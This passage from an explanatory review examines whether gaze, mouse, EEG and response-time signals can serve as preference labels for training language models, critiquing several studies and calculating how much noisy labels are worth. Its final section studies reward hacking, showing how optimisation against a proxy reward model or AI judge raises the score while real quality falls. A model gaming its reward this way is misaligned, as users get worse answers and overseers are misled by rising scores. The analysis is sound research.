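The test sets are small. OASST1 has 416 test pairs, so the rise from 65.9% to 70.2% amounts to about 18 more correct answers. If the two models disagreed on 80 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9 (the square root of 80). The researchers trained each model three times, which shows how much the results vary with the random start of training, but not with the questions in the test set. The table also shows the best of up to six versions of the model with gaze, picked by their test scores.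 Still, every version beat the model without gaze on both datasets, and the largest HelpSteer2 gain, about 33 pairs out of 364, is hard to explain by chance.

A bigger concern is that the models without gaze were weak. On RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, the Mistral model without gaze was right 41.2% of the time. Reversing all its choices would have raised that to 58.8%, almost as high as the version with synthetic gaze. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute the low scores to fairly small language models and training sets. Synthetic gaze clearly helped these models, but it might do little for a reward model that already works well.

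### What synthetic gaze can add

The gaze predictor sees only the text, which the reward model sees too. If g(text) stands for the predicted reading times, then

P(A preferred | text, g(text)) = P(A preferred | text)

where "text" means the question and both answers. Once we know the text, the predicted reading times tell us nothing more about which answer a person will prefer, because anyone could calculate them from the text. If one reader loves an answer's jokes and another finds them tiresome, the predictor gives the same reading times for both. An ideal reward model would therefore gain nothing from synthetic gaze.

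Real reward models aren't ideal, so a number calculated from their input can still help them. For example, a simple program that predicts house prices from each house's length and width may predict better if it is also given the floor area. The floor area adds no new information, but the program no longer has to learn to multiply the two numbers.

The predictor also adds some information from outside the preference data. One of the two predictors that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used was trained on eye-tracking recordings of people reading about 800 sentences, and it may have learned which words tend to slow readers down. Those recordings show how people read in general, but they don't show whether anyone liked a chatbot's answer, because the readers weren't judging chatbots.

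### What else could explain the gain

GazeReward makes two changes that could each raise accuracy even if the gaze numbers were meaningless. It adds a network with its own adjustable parameters, while fine-tuning the language model itself through a limited set of added parameters to save memory. It also places gaze vectors in front of the text, which makes the input roughly twice as long and gives the model more room for intermediate calculations. Noise in the input can also stop a model from memorising a small training set, and these models trained on only about 6,000 pairs.

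The main results compare GazeReward only with a reward model that has no gaze vectors, so they can't separate these explanations. Three control experiments could tell them apart, each keeping the extra network but changing its inputs.

| Numbers fed to the extra network | What it would mean if accuracy rose just as much |
|---|---|
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | The extra parameters or longer input caused the gain |
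| The predicted reading times, shuffled among the words of each answer | It doesn't matter which words readers look at |
| The length and rarity of each word | Simple facts about words are enough, without eye-tracking data |

If the real predictions beat all three controls, that would be good evidence that knowledge of human reading helps a reward model, but it would not be evidence about any individual's preference.

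### Spreading a reward over the words

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used synthetic gaze for a different purpose. A reward model normally gives one score for a whole answer, so the language model has to work out over many attempts which words earned it. The researchers divided the score among the tokens according to their predicted reading times:

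r_i = R × exp(t_i) / (exp(t_1) + exp(t_2) + ... + exp(t_n))

R is the score for the whole answer, t_i is the predicted reading time of token i, and r_i is the part of R assigned to token i. These parts add up to R.

The researchers also published average gaze values for different kinds of word. Verbs had the highest value (0.27), followed by nouns (0.23), adverbs (0.15) and adjectives (0.14), while words such as "the" had 0.04. If we treat these values as reading times and give the sentence "The old bridge collapsed" a reward of 1, the formula divides it like this:

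| Word | Gaze value | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| old | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| bridge | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| collapsed | 0.27 | 0.28 |

An equal split would give each word 0.25, so gaze makes little difference here. But the result depends heavily on the units. If the values were in seconds and we converted them to milliseconds, "collapsed" would receive almost all of the reward.

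Galliamov and colleagues tested the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. They also tested a GazeReward-style reward model, which gives one score per answer, as is usual. For a fair comparison, they scored all the trained language models with a reward model they hadn't used in training. Quality in the table is the improvement in this score, averaged over three training runs.

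| Method | Llama: steps until the score levelled off | Llama: quality | Mistral: steps until the score levelled off | Mistral: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 41.4 | 1.09 | 53.4 | 1.21 |
| Reward model with synthetic gaze | 28.3 | 1.19 | 29.2 | 1.10 |
| Reward spread by synthetic gaze | 22.3 | 1.22 | 30.6 | 1.16 |

Both methods sped up training, but neither clearly improved the final quality. The gaze versions scored slightly higher with Llama and slightly lower with Mistral, but scores varied by as much between runs. With another algorithm, GRPO, training was about 1.3 times as fast. Faster training would save developers computing time but wouldn't reduce the number of preference labels needed to train the reward model.

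The results also provide an early test of whether GazeReward's higher accuracy leads to a better language model. They suggest that it leads to a similar model sooner.

Much of the third method's speed-up probably comes from spreading the reward across tokens, whether or not gaze decides the shares. *Dense Reward for Free* (2024), which Galliamov and colleagues cite as their inspiration, also sped up training, but without gaze. It divided the reward using the reward model's own attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on each token. Galliamov and colleagues compared their method with a single reward for the whole answer, but not with attention weights or an equal split. The comparison with an equal split matters most, because gaze may produce something close to one.

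Reading time is also a doubtful guide to which words deserve credit or blame for an answer's score. In the published averages, numerals had a gaze value of 0.04, about the same as "the". If an answer got a low score because of one wrong date, the formula would assign more of the blame to the surrounding nouns and verbs than to the date.

### Do people read preferred answers differently?

Recorded gaze could contain information that isn't in the text, because two people can read the same answer differently. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded gaze for the OASST-ETC dataset. They chose 360 questions from OASST1, each with two contrasting answers, and divided them into eight groups of 45. Three people worked on each group, 24 in all, and each person judged 30 of the 45 questions, skipping those they didn't feel qualified to assess. They read and rated one answer, then the other, then picked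 the better one. The answers averaged 58 words, and readers never looked directly at about half the words.

People spent slightly longer on each word of the rejected answers, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations in total reading time per word. If such differences follow a normal distribution, always picking the answer with less reading time per word would be right about 58% of the time. This calculation uses reading times averaged over everyone who read a pair, so predictions from a single reader's gaze would probably be less accurate.

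In the experiment with AI-generated images, people looked slightly longer at the picture they chose, but here they spent longer on each word of the answer they rejected. The two results are compatible, because the preferred answers were also longer and so could take more time in total. But a developer who assumed that people look longer at what they prefer, and measured time per word, would pick the wrong answer more often than the right one.

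Length may explain part of the result. In their own recordings, Chang and colleagues found that people who reach the end of a short answer often reread it. If the same happened here, the shorter, rejected answers would get more reading time per word whether or not they were worse. But the first fixation on each word was also 0.18 standard deviations longer in rejected answers, which rereading doesn't explain. Those words may have been more confusing or less expected.

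The analysis used the original OASST1 labels, which came from other people, even though the participants chose an answer each time. It therefore shows how people read answers that others had rejected. Repeating the analysis with each reader's own choices would better test whether gaze reveals personal preference.

The researchers also ran one of the GazeReward predictors on the same answers, so recorded and synthetic gaze can be compared directly. The table gives the extra reading on rejected answers, in standard deviations.

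| Measure, per word | Recorded gaze | Synthetic gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| First fixation | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.06 (not significant) |

The synthetic first fixations separated chosen from rejected answers about as well as the recorded ones did. The predictor had no information about anyone's opinion, so the difference in its fixations must come from the wording of the answers. Wording may also explain some of the difference in the recorded gaze. In a smaller set of 107 pairs with what the paper calls unanimous annotations, all three recorded measures still differed significantly between chosen and rejected answers, but none of the synthetic ones did.

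Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found little evidence that a model must attend to text as people do to judge it well, although some researchers hope that gaze will help by making models' attention more human. The attention of the plain Llama 3.1 model generally matched people's reading more closely than did the attention of its instruction-tuned version or of a reward model built on it.

### Training on eye-tracking data

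Researchers have already used gaze as feedback to tune language models on a narrow task. In *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, Kiegeland, Reich and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking data with DPO to train models to write text with a chosen sentiment, such as positive or negative, and concluded that the feedback can be valuable. In the GazeReward paper, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe the method as specific to its task and dataset. Sentiment is also much simpler than quality, because an answer can have the chosen sentiment and still be useless.

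Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, trained a model to recognise grammatical sentences. They used gaze recordings of 38 people reading sentences from 153 pairs, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. Each person read only one sentence from each pair. Readers tend to slow down and look back at a grammatical error, and the researchers wanted the model to learn how strongly each error disrupted reading.

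They trained a Mistral model with DPO, treating the grammatical sentence as the preferred answer, and added a second term to the loss:

total loss = DPO loss + α × similarity × gaze difference

Similarity measures how alike the two sentences are in the model's internal representation, from −1 to 1. Gaze difference is the distance between two lists of reading measures, one for each sentence. Training reduces the loss, so the model learns less similar representations for sentences that people read differently. With α at 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9, the penalty is 0.18 if the gaze difference is 2 and 0.045 if it is 0.5.

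The researchers then tested the model on new sentences without gaze data. "Similar sentences" in the table share constructions and vocabulary with the training data.

| Training | Accuracy on similar sentences | Accuracy on other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral model) | 76.6% | 72.9% |
| DPO on text only | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| DPO with the similarity penalty, without gaze | 76.2% | 73.7% |
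| DPO with recorded gaze | 80.2% | 79.3% |

Training with recorded gaze gave the best results, but DPO on text alone had made the model worse, so the fairer comparison is with the original model. Compared with that model, gaze training added 3.6 points on similar sentences and 6.5 on the others. Penalising similarity without any gaze data produced about half of the improvement over text-only DPO.

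The other half could come from gaze or from the strength of the penalty, because multiplying by the gaze difference changes the penalty's average size as well as how it varies between sentences. Shuffling the gaze differences between sentence pairs would keep the average the same while breaking the link with what people read. Bondar and colleagues didn't report such a test.

Using each reader's gaze separately barely improved accuracy over averaging it across readers. With the full set of gaze measures, accuracy on similar sentences was 80.2% with separate readers and 79.8% with the average. The researchers also added synthetic gaze for 30 more sentence pairs to a simpler version of the method, but accuracy hardly changed. The synthetic data contained only counts, such as the number of fixations, and no durations.

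Even if the gaze signal is real, it reflects grammatical problems. The readers never compared two outputs, and modern chatbots write almost entirely grammatical sentences, so gaze data that helps a model detect a missing verb might not help it choose between two fluent explanations.

### Webcams and mice

Chang and colleagues come closest to testing gaze as a preference label for ordinary chatbot answers. In their dataset, IFLLM, 59 crowd workers picked topics they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions on each. For 695 questions, they saw answers from two models side by side and said which they preferred. The website recorded their mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second.

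The preferences were hard to predict from the text. The workers weren't experts on their topics, and the answers came from capable models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, so there were few obvious mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the pairs without any training on them and agreed with the workers 53.0% of the time. Reward models that the researchers trained on the text agreed about 55% of the time.

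The decoder was a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. Its inputs included how long the person spent on each answer, the furthest point they reached in it, and where they were in it at different times.

| What the prediction used | Agreement with the workers' choices |
|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% |
| Gaze | 60.9% |
| Mouse | 62.7% |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% |
| Mouse and gaze, without selecting features on all the data | 60.7% |

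The last row is the safest estimate, because selecting features on all the data may have inflated the 64.2% and the separate figures for mouse and gaze. The mouse and gaze figures differ by only about 12 of the 695 choices, which is too few to firmly establish that the mouse predicts preferences better.

Even 60.7% is higher than the text models' accuracy, as we would expect if behaviour contains information that the text does not, which synthetic gaze could never provide. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the text models and the decoder are different kinds of program, but the accuracy of one text model also rose, from 55.5% to 59.0%, when the researchers gave it the selected behavioural features.

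Mouse position helps predict preference partly because people have to move the mouse into a long answer's text box to scroll, and it then roughly follows their eyes. With short answers, the mouse may sit anywhere, so the decoder relied more on gaze. One informative feature was the furthest point the person reached in an answer, because people were more likely to prefer an answer they had read further. Any website can measure scrolling without a camera, which makes it a serious alternative to webcam gaze.

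Someone who reads further into an answer doesn't necessarily like it. A worker in a hurry might read only one of the two answers and choose it for that reason. The decoder would predict that choice correctly, but the label would reflect which answer the worker happened to read.

Some features may also have captured the act of choosing, because they covered the whole time an answer was on the screen, including when workers were entering their ratings and preferences below it. If the mouse crossed the preferred answer on its way to a button, the decoder could have used that movement, much as the last fixation can reveal a choice between images. Other features left out the rating periods, but the researchers had to estimate when those were. Stopping the recording before the questions appeared would remove this uncertainty.

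Twenty-seven workers completed 80% of the tasks, so unless the researchers put all of each worker's data in either the training set or the test set, the decoder was also tested mostly on people it had been trained on. It predicted ratings of single answers poorly, explaining only about 5% of the variation on a five-point scale.

### Better answers from mouse data?

Chang and colleagues then used the decoder's predictions to train eight small language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the chatbots' answers, then applied DPO using the predicted preferences. GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's answers to 300 new questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after DPO. The table shows the average gain across the eight models.

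| Source of the preference labels | Gain in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.108 |
| Predicted from text | 0.122 |
| Predicted from gaze | 0.111 |
| Predicted from the mouse | 0.345 |
| Predicted from mouse and gaze | 0.189 |

Labels from gaze did no better than labels from text. Labels from mouse data gave nearly three times the gain of labels from text and improved all eight models. The gain was largest for long answers (0.43, compared with 0.22 for short ones), which fits the idea that scrolling makes mouse data informative. But adding gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain by almost half, even though it had made the predictions slightly more accurate. The researchers suspect that the decoder learned from noise in the webcam data.

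The strangest result is that predictions from the mouse worked better than the choices they were meant to predict. Chang and colleagues suggest that confidence explains this. The decoder gives a probability for each choice, and they used a variant of DPO that can give confident predictions more weight. The workers' choices had no confidence ratings, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them. The two rows therefore differ in training method as well as labels. A decoder can also smooth out careless choices by learning from many workers at once. To separate these explanations, the researchers could give every mouse prediction the same confidence and train again, or ask workers how sure they are.

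Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so the mouse result is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions. Another training run might still give a different ranking. A gain of a third of a point is also modest on a ten-point scale. After training on mouse labels, the new answer won 53.5% of comparisons with the old one and lost 42.0%.

An AI judge may also score answers by different criteria from the people whose preferences the experiment was meant to capture. Chang and colleagues checked this with human raters, but only for one language model (Llama 3.2 3B), 30 questions and two raters per answer. The raters scored the model's answers 0.38 points higher after it was trained on mouse and gaze labels, and found them more relevant and factual but less informative. They saw no improvement after it was trained on labels from text, although the paper gives two different figures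 for that result. GPT-4.1 mini, which scored the same model's answers to all 300 questions, instead gave text labels the larger gain (0.54, against 0.38 for mouse and gaze). The largest gain in the experiment came from training on mouse data alone, and only the AI judge scored those answers.

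## How much is a noisy physiological label worth?

If a decoder picks the option a person preferred 64% of the time, and its errors are random, about 13 of its labels carry as much signal as one accurate label. Collecting more labels makes up for random errors, but not for a mistake the decoder keeps repeating, such as favouring longer answers. People's own choices contain errors too, so it may take fewer than 13 decoded labels to match one click.

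### The cost of random errors

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a decoder reads each person's preference correctly 64% of the time. The share of labels in favour of A is then 0.70 × 0.64 + 0.30 × 0.36, or 55.6%. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5.6, or 28% of its true size. In general, the lead shrinks to 2p − 1 times its true size, where p is the probability that a label is right. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training language models with noisy labels, proves that DPO learns this weakened preference instead of the true one.

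To recover the true lead, the developer can divide the observed lead by 0.28. But this also multiplies the random error in the estimate by 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so bringing it back down takes 3.6², or about 13, times as many labels. The general formula is

noisy labels needed to match one accurate label = 1 / (2p − 1)²

The same factor appears in learning theory. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that the number of examples a learner needs grows at least in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)², even if the learner is a quantum computer. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) credits Angluin and Laird with a theorem on how many examples are enough. It also explains that learning remains possible because the correct rule still disagrees with the noisy labels less often than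 a bad rule does. With labels that are 64% accurate, the correct rule disagrees with 36% of them and a rule that is wrong in a tenth of cases disagrees with 38.8%, a difference of 2.8 percentage points that takes a lot of data to detect.

Another way to value a label is by the information it carries:

bits per label = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A label for one of two equally likely options carries 1 bit if it is always right and none if it is a coin toss. The table applies both formulas to four reported accuracies: 64% for mouse and webcam gaze (Chang and colleagues), 68% for laboratory gaze (Papadopoulos and colleagues), 80.68% for EEG and generated images (Zhang and colleagues), and 91% for EEG and a robot's errors (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017, *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*).

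| Signal | Accuracy | Labels needed to match one accurate label | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and webcam gaze | 64% | 13 | 0.06 bits |
| Laboratory gaze | 68% | 8 | 0.10 bits |
| EEG, satisfaction with an image | 81% | 2.7 | 0.29 bits |
| EEG, errors by a robot | 91% | 1.5 | 0.56 bits |

Small differences in accuracy matter a lot near 50%. If the true accuracy of the mouse and gaze decoder is 61%, the safer estimate, it takes about 21 labels instead of 13. Accuracy here means agreement with people's stated preferences, which the researchers used to score each preference decoder.

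### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that errors are symmetric, so the decoder mistakes A for B as often as B for A. It also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake on one label doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

The two answers should also be about equally common. If people like 90% of a chatbot's responses, a decoder that always outputs "liked" is 90% accurate. Under the formula, each of its labels would be worth more than half an accurate label, even though they contain no information.

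Even with balanced classes, the figure of 13 applies only when people are almost evenly split. If 70% of people prefer A, it takes about 15 labels at 64% accuracy to match one accurate label, and if 90% prefer A, it takes about 34. The number rises because accurate labels mostly agree in a lopsided comparison, so a few are enough to settle it.

A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, where ε is the share of labels that are wrong:

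corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the model gives A a 70% chance of winning, so the ordinary loss is 0.36 if the label is A and 1.20 if it is B. With ε at 0.36, the corrected losses are −0.73 and 2.29. If the person really preferred A, the average corrected loss is 0.64 × (−0.73) + 0.36 × 2.29, or 0.36, the same as an accurate label would give. But the correction also widens the gap between the two possible losses by the same factor of 3.6 as before. It removes the bias from the labels, but the developer still needs many more of them.

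The method also requires an estimate of the error rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes in its theory that the developer knows this rate, but in practice tunes it by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, well below the 36% error rate of a decoder that is right 64% of the time.

### Pooling independent readings

If several readings of the same preference have independent errors, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. The table shows the result for readings that are each right 64% of the time.

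| Number of readings | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 11 | 83% |
| 21 | 91% |
| 65 | 99% |

Reaching 90% accuracy takes about 20 readings, or about 33 if each is right only 61% of the time. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves a general version of this result for paid online workers. The number of repeats must grow with the logarithm of 1/(target error rate), divided by a measure of the crowd's reliability.

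Researchers can't record one person's first reaction to an answer 20 times. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from many similar pairs instead of repeated readings of each one.

### When everyone's reading is wrong in the same way

A decoder might always pick the longer answer, because people spend more time on it. If people prefer the longer answer in 64% of pairs, the decoder would be right 64% of the time. Recording 21 people instead of one wouldn't improve its accuracy, since it would give the same label for all of them. A reward model trained on a million such labels would reliably learn that longer is better, and would be wrong about every pair in which people preferred the shorter answer.

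Pooling can even lower accuracy. Suppose a pupil decoder tends to pick darker pictures, and the better picture is darker in half of all pairs. The decoder is right 88% of the time in those pairs but only 40% of the time in the others.

| Pairs | One reading is right | Majority of 21 readings is right |
|---|---|---|
| The better picture is darker | 88% | Almost 100% |
| The better picture is brighter | 40% | 17% |
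| All pairs | 64% | 59% |

The decoder's overall accuracy is still 64%, but averaging makes the bias stronger instead of cancelling the errors. With enough readings, the majority would always favor the darker picture and be right half the time.

Most shared errors are less extreme. If the errors in k readings have an average correlation of ρ, the readings are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent readings. If ρ is 0.2, 21 readings are worth about 4 independent ones, and no number of readings is worth more than 5. The majority would then be right only about 75% of the time, however many people the developer recorded.

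Researchers have measured this effect in panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had an average error correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. The errors in decoded labels may be more or less correlated than these, but when several people look at the same dark picture, its darkness is an obvious source of shared error.

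*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a method for this problem that learns how the chance of a wrong label depends on features such as length. In its experiments, ordinary DPO lost accuracy quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, while the new method lost it more slowly. A developer could try the same with brightness, but would first have to know that brightness was causing wrong labels.

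### How noise limits a correlation

When researchers report a correlation instead of an accuracy, random error makes the relationship look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation. The limit that reliability sets on a correlation follows from a more general formula, which holds on average when the errors in the two measurements are unrelated:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

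The average fMRI reliability in Elliott's review was about 0.4. If people's ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the highest correlation to expect between the scan and the ratings is √(0.4 × 0.8), or 0.57, even if both reflect the same preference. A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.40.

The limit also applies to choices between two options. If both measurements are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.57 means they rank a random pair the same way about 69% of the time. A brain decoder could therefore disagree with people's ratings on nearly a third of pairs without missing anything about what they want.

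This argument can easily become an excuse, because the correlation would also be low if the scan measured something else. The fMRI figure is for comparisons between people, not between outputs. Errors shared by the two measurements can also push the observed correlation above the limit. For example, if bright pictures both affect the pupil and make people rate more generously, the two measurements will agree for a reason unrelated to quality.

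### Clicks are noisy too

People don't always make the same choice when they compare the same two answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without personal information about them. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). If they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". They could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may be ties rather than reversals.

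We can use the 68% to estimate how accurate a single click is. Suppose each click matches the person's settled preference with probability c, and the errors in the two sessions are independent. The two clicks agree if both are right or both are wrong, so c² + (1 − c)² = 0.68, which gives c = 0.8. By the formula for random errors, it would take about 2.8 clicks to match one perfectly accurate label.

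This could make a decoder look much better or no better at all. Suppose a decoder matches clicks 64% of the time. If people sometimes click carelessly but their eyes still reflect what they like, the decoder's errors are unrelated to the errors in the clicks. The decoder then matches settled preferences about 73% of the time, and one click is worth fewer than two decoded labels. If a passing mood affects both the eyes and the clicks in the same way, the decoder matches settled preferences only 58% of the time, and one click is again worth about 13 decoded labels. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only ten people, and the answer may differ for other kinds of comparison.

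Inconsistency is also common when people give scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the public dataset PRISM, annotators' scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of cases. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, 29% of the ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points.

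These errors weren't symmetric. In the second dataset, the less consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if clicks are also biased in one direction, collecting more of them won't fully solve the problem either.

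Different people agree even less on some tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two annotators agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56.0% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, or about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in taste. If a developer wants to know what one particular person finds persuasive, a decoder that is right 64% of the time gives better labels than a stranger whose clicks agree with that person 56% of the time. It would take about 69 of the stranger's clicks to match one accurate label.

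On the same two tasks, AI judges agreed with the majority of annotators 72.0% and 81.3% of the time. A majority is easier to match than an individual, but the AI judges' labels need no sensors.

### When there is no click

A weak signal is most useful where people give no explicit feedback. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose users rate 20 of 1,000 answers this way, and a decoder with 64% accuracy labels all 1,000. If we treat the users' ratings as perfectly accurate, the decoder's labels are worth about 78 of them, or about 48 if the decoder is 61% accurate. The decoder would need only 57% accuracy to match the 20 ratings.

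This calculation favours the decoder. It assumes that every user agrees to be recorded, that the decoder's errors are independent, and that it works as well on single answers as it did on pairs, which Chang's results don't support. Independence matters because 1,000 labels that are all biased towards long answers could be worth less than the 20 clicks. However, the users who click may be unusual, and labels from everyone would help correct for that.

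### Weighting uncertain clicks

Where clicks exist, a sensor could show which ones to trust. Suppose half of all clicks are right 95% of the time and the other half are right 65% of the time. The table shows how many accurate labels 100 such clicks are worth in close comparisons, depending on how the developer uses them.

| What the developer does | Value of 100 clicks |
|---|---|
| Treats all clicks alike | 36 |
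| Weights each click by its true reliability | 45 |
| Drops the less reliable half | 41 |
| Weights clicks using a detector that is right 66% of the time | 37 |
| Drops the clicks that this detector flags | 24 |

Perfect knowledge of which clicks are reliable would raise their value by a quarter. Gaze switching identified confident choices with 66% accuracy, and a detector that accurate would raise the value by only about 3%. Using the same detector to discard clicks would reduce their value by a third, because it would throw away too many good ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't test either use in training.

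Training algorithms can also find doubtful labels without a sensor. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training how likely each label is to be wrong. When the researchers deliberately flipped 20% of the labels, these estimates distinguished flipped labels from the rest with a ranking score (AUC) of 0.73. Gaze switching had a score of 0.70, but for distinguishing levels of the annotator's own confidence.

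*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how much weighting can help. The researchers flipped labels at random, trained language models on them, and compared these models' answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two sets of answers are equally good.

| Training method | 10% of labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
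|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 34.5% |
| DPO weighted by reliability | 53.4% | 55.1% |

The weighted version did better with flipped labels than ordinary DPO did with the original ones, possibly because the original labels contained errors too. *PLC-DPO* reports that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the test questions. The judge in this experiment was also a reward model, not a person. The flips were random, so the result doesn't show that weighting would fix a decoder's shared errors.

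### What response time adds

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this to measure how much better one option is, which a single click doesn't show. They assume a simple drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, r. With the decision threshold at 1, the model gives

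probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

average decision time = tanh(r) / r

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The table shows what this means for four differences in reward, with time in the model's own units.

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
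| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Between the last two rows, the choices hardly change but the decision time almost halves. Response time therefore adds the most information when one option is clearly better. It adds almost none when the options are nearly tied, because decision time hardly varies there. It therefore can't replace the extra labels that close comparisons need.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that response times make estimates more precise when preferences are strong, and they confirmed this on synthetic and semi-synthetic data. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) had earlier combined choices and response times in a system that also selected which comparisons to show. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that its method can't always adapt to the tastes of a new kind of person from choices alone,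 but can if it also has their response times.

Real response times include more than the decision. Sawarni and colleagues subtract a fixed delay for taking in the options. This is reasonable for pictures, but they note that with text the delay can depend on what the person is reading. Someone might spend 100 seconds reading a long answer and two seconds choosing. Without a good estimate of the reading time, a developer could mistake time spent reading for difficulty in choosing.

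## Would a model trained on these signals learn what people want?

A model trained on bodily signals would probably learn some of what people want, along with anything else that produces the same signals. Those other causes matter more in training than in prediction, because training favors answers with high scores, including those the decoder scores too high. The closest field evidence comes from social media that ranks posts by engagement, and it is mixed. A more basic limit is that people can't react to mistakes they don't notice, so the signals would miss them.

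### When the score becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but with more optimisation the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

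When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

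Random errors alone don't usually cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. If quality accounts for 40% of the variation in the proxy score, 40% of the apparent gain is real. The fall suggests that their proxies also had systematic errors, or rare but extreme ones.

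An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a useful signal can become harmful. A chatbot can give three answers to a question, and each is scored 60% on quality and 40% on arousal. The arousal values are invented.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | Quality | Arousal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 49% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
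| Dull | 49% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Lurid | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If we draw pairs of different answers from this chatbot, the better answer has the higher score 92% of the time, because the lurid answer is rare. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Penalty (λ) | Clear | Dull | Lurid | Average score | Average quality |
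|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 2% | 12% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

A developer who watched only the score would see it improve in every row.

Recent experiments with AI judges show a similar problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using a judge that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time. The reward from the judge rose sharply, while the reward from the panel rose much less and levelled off. Using a judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The EEG decoder for generated images was right 81% of the time, and the gaze decoders were less accurate.

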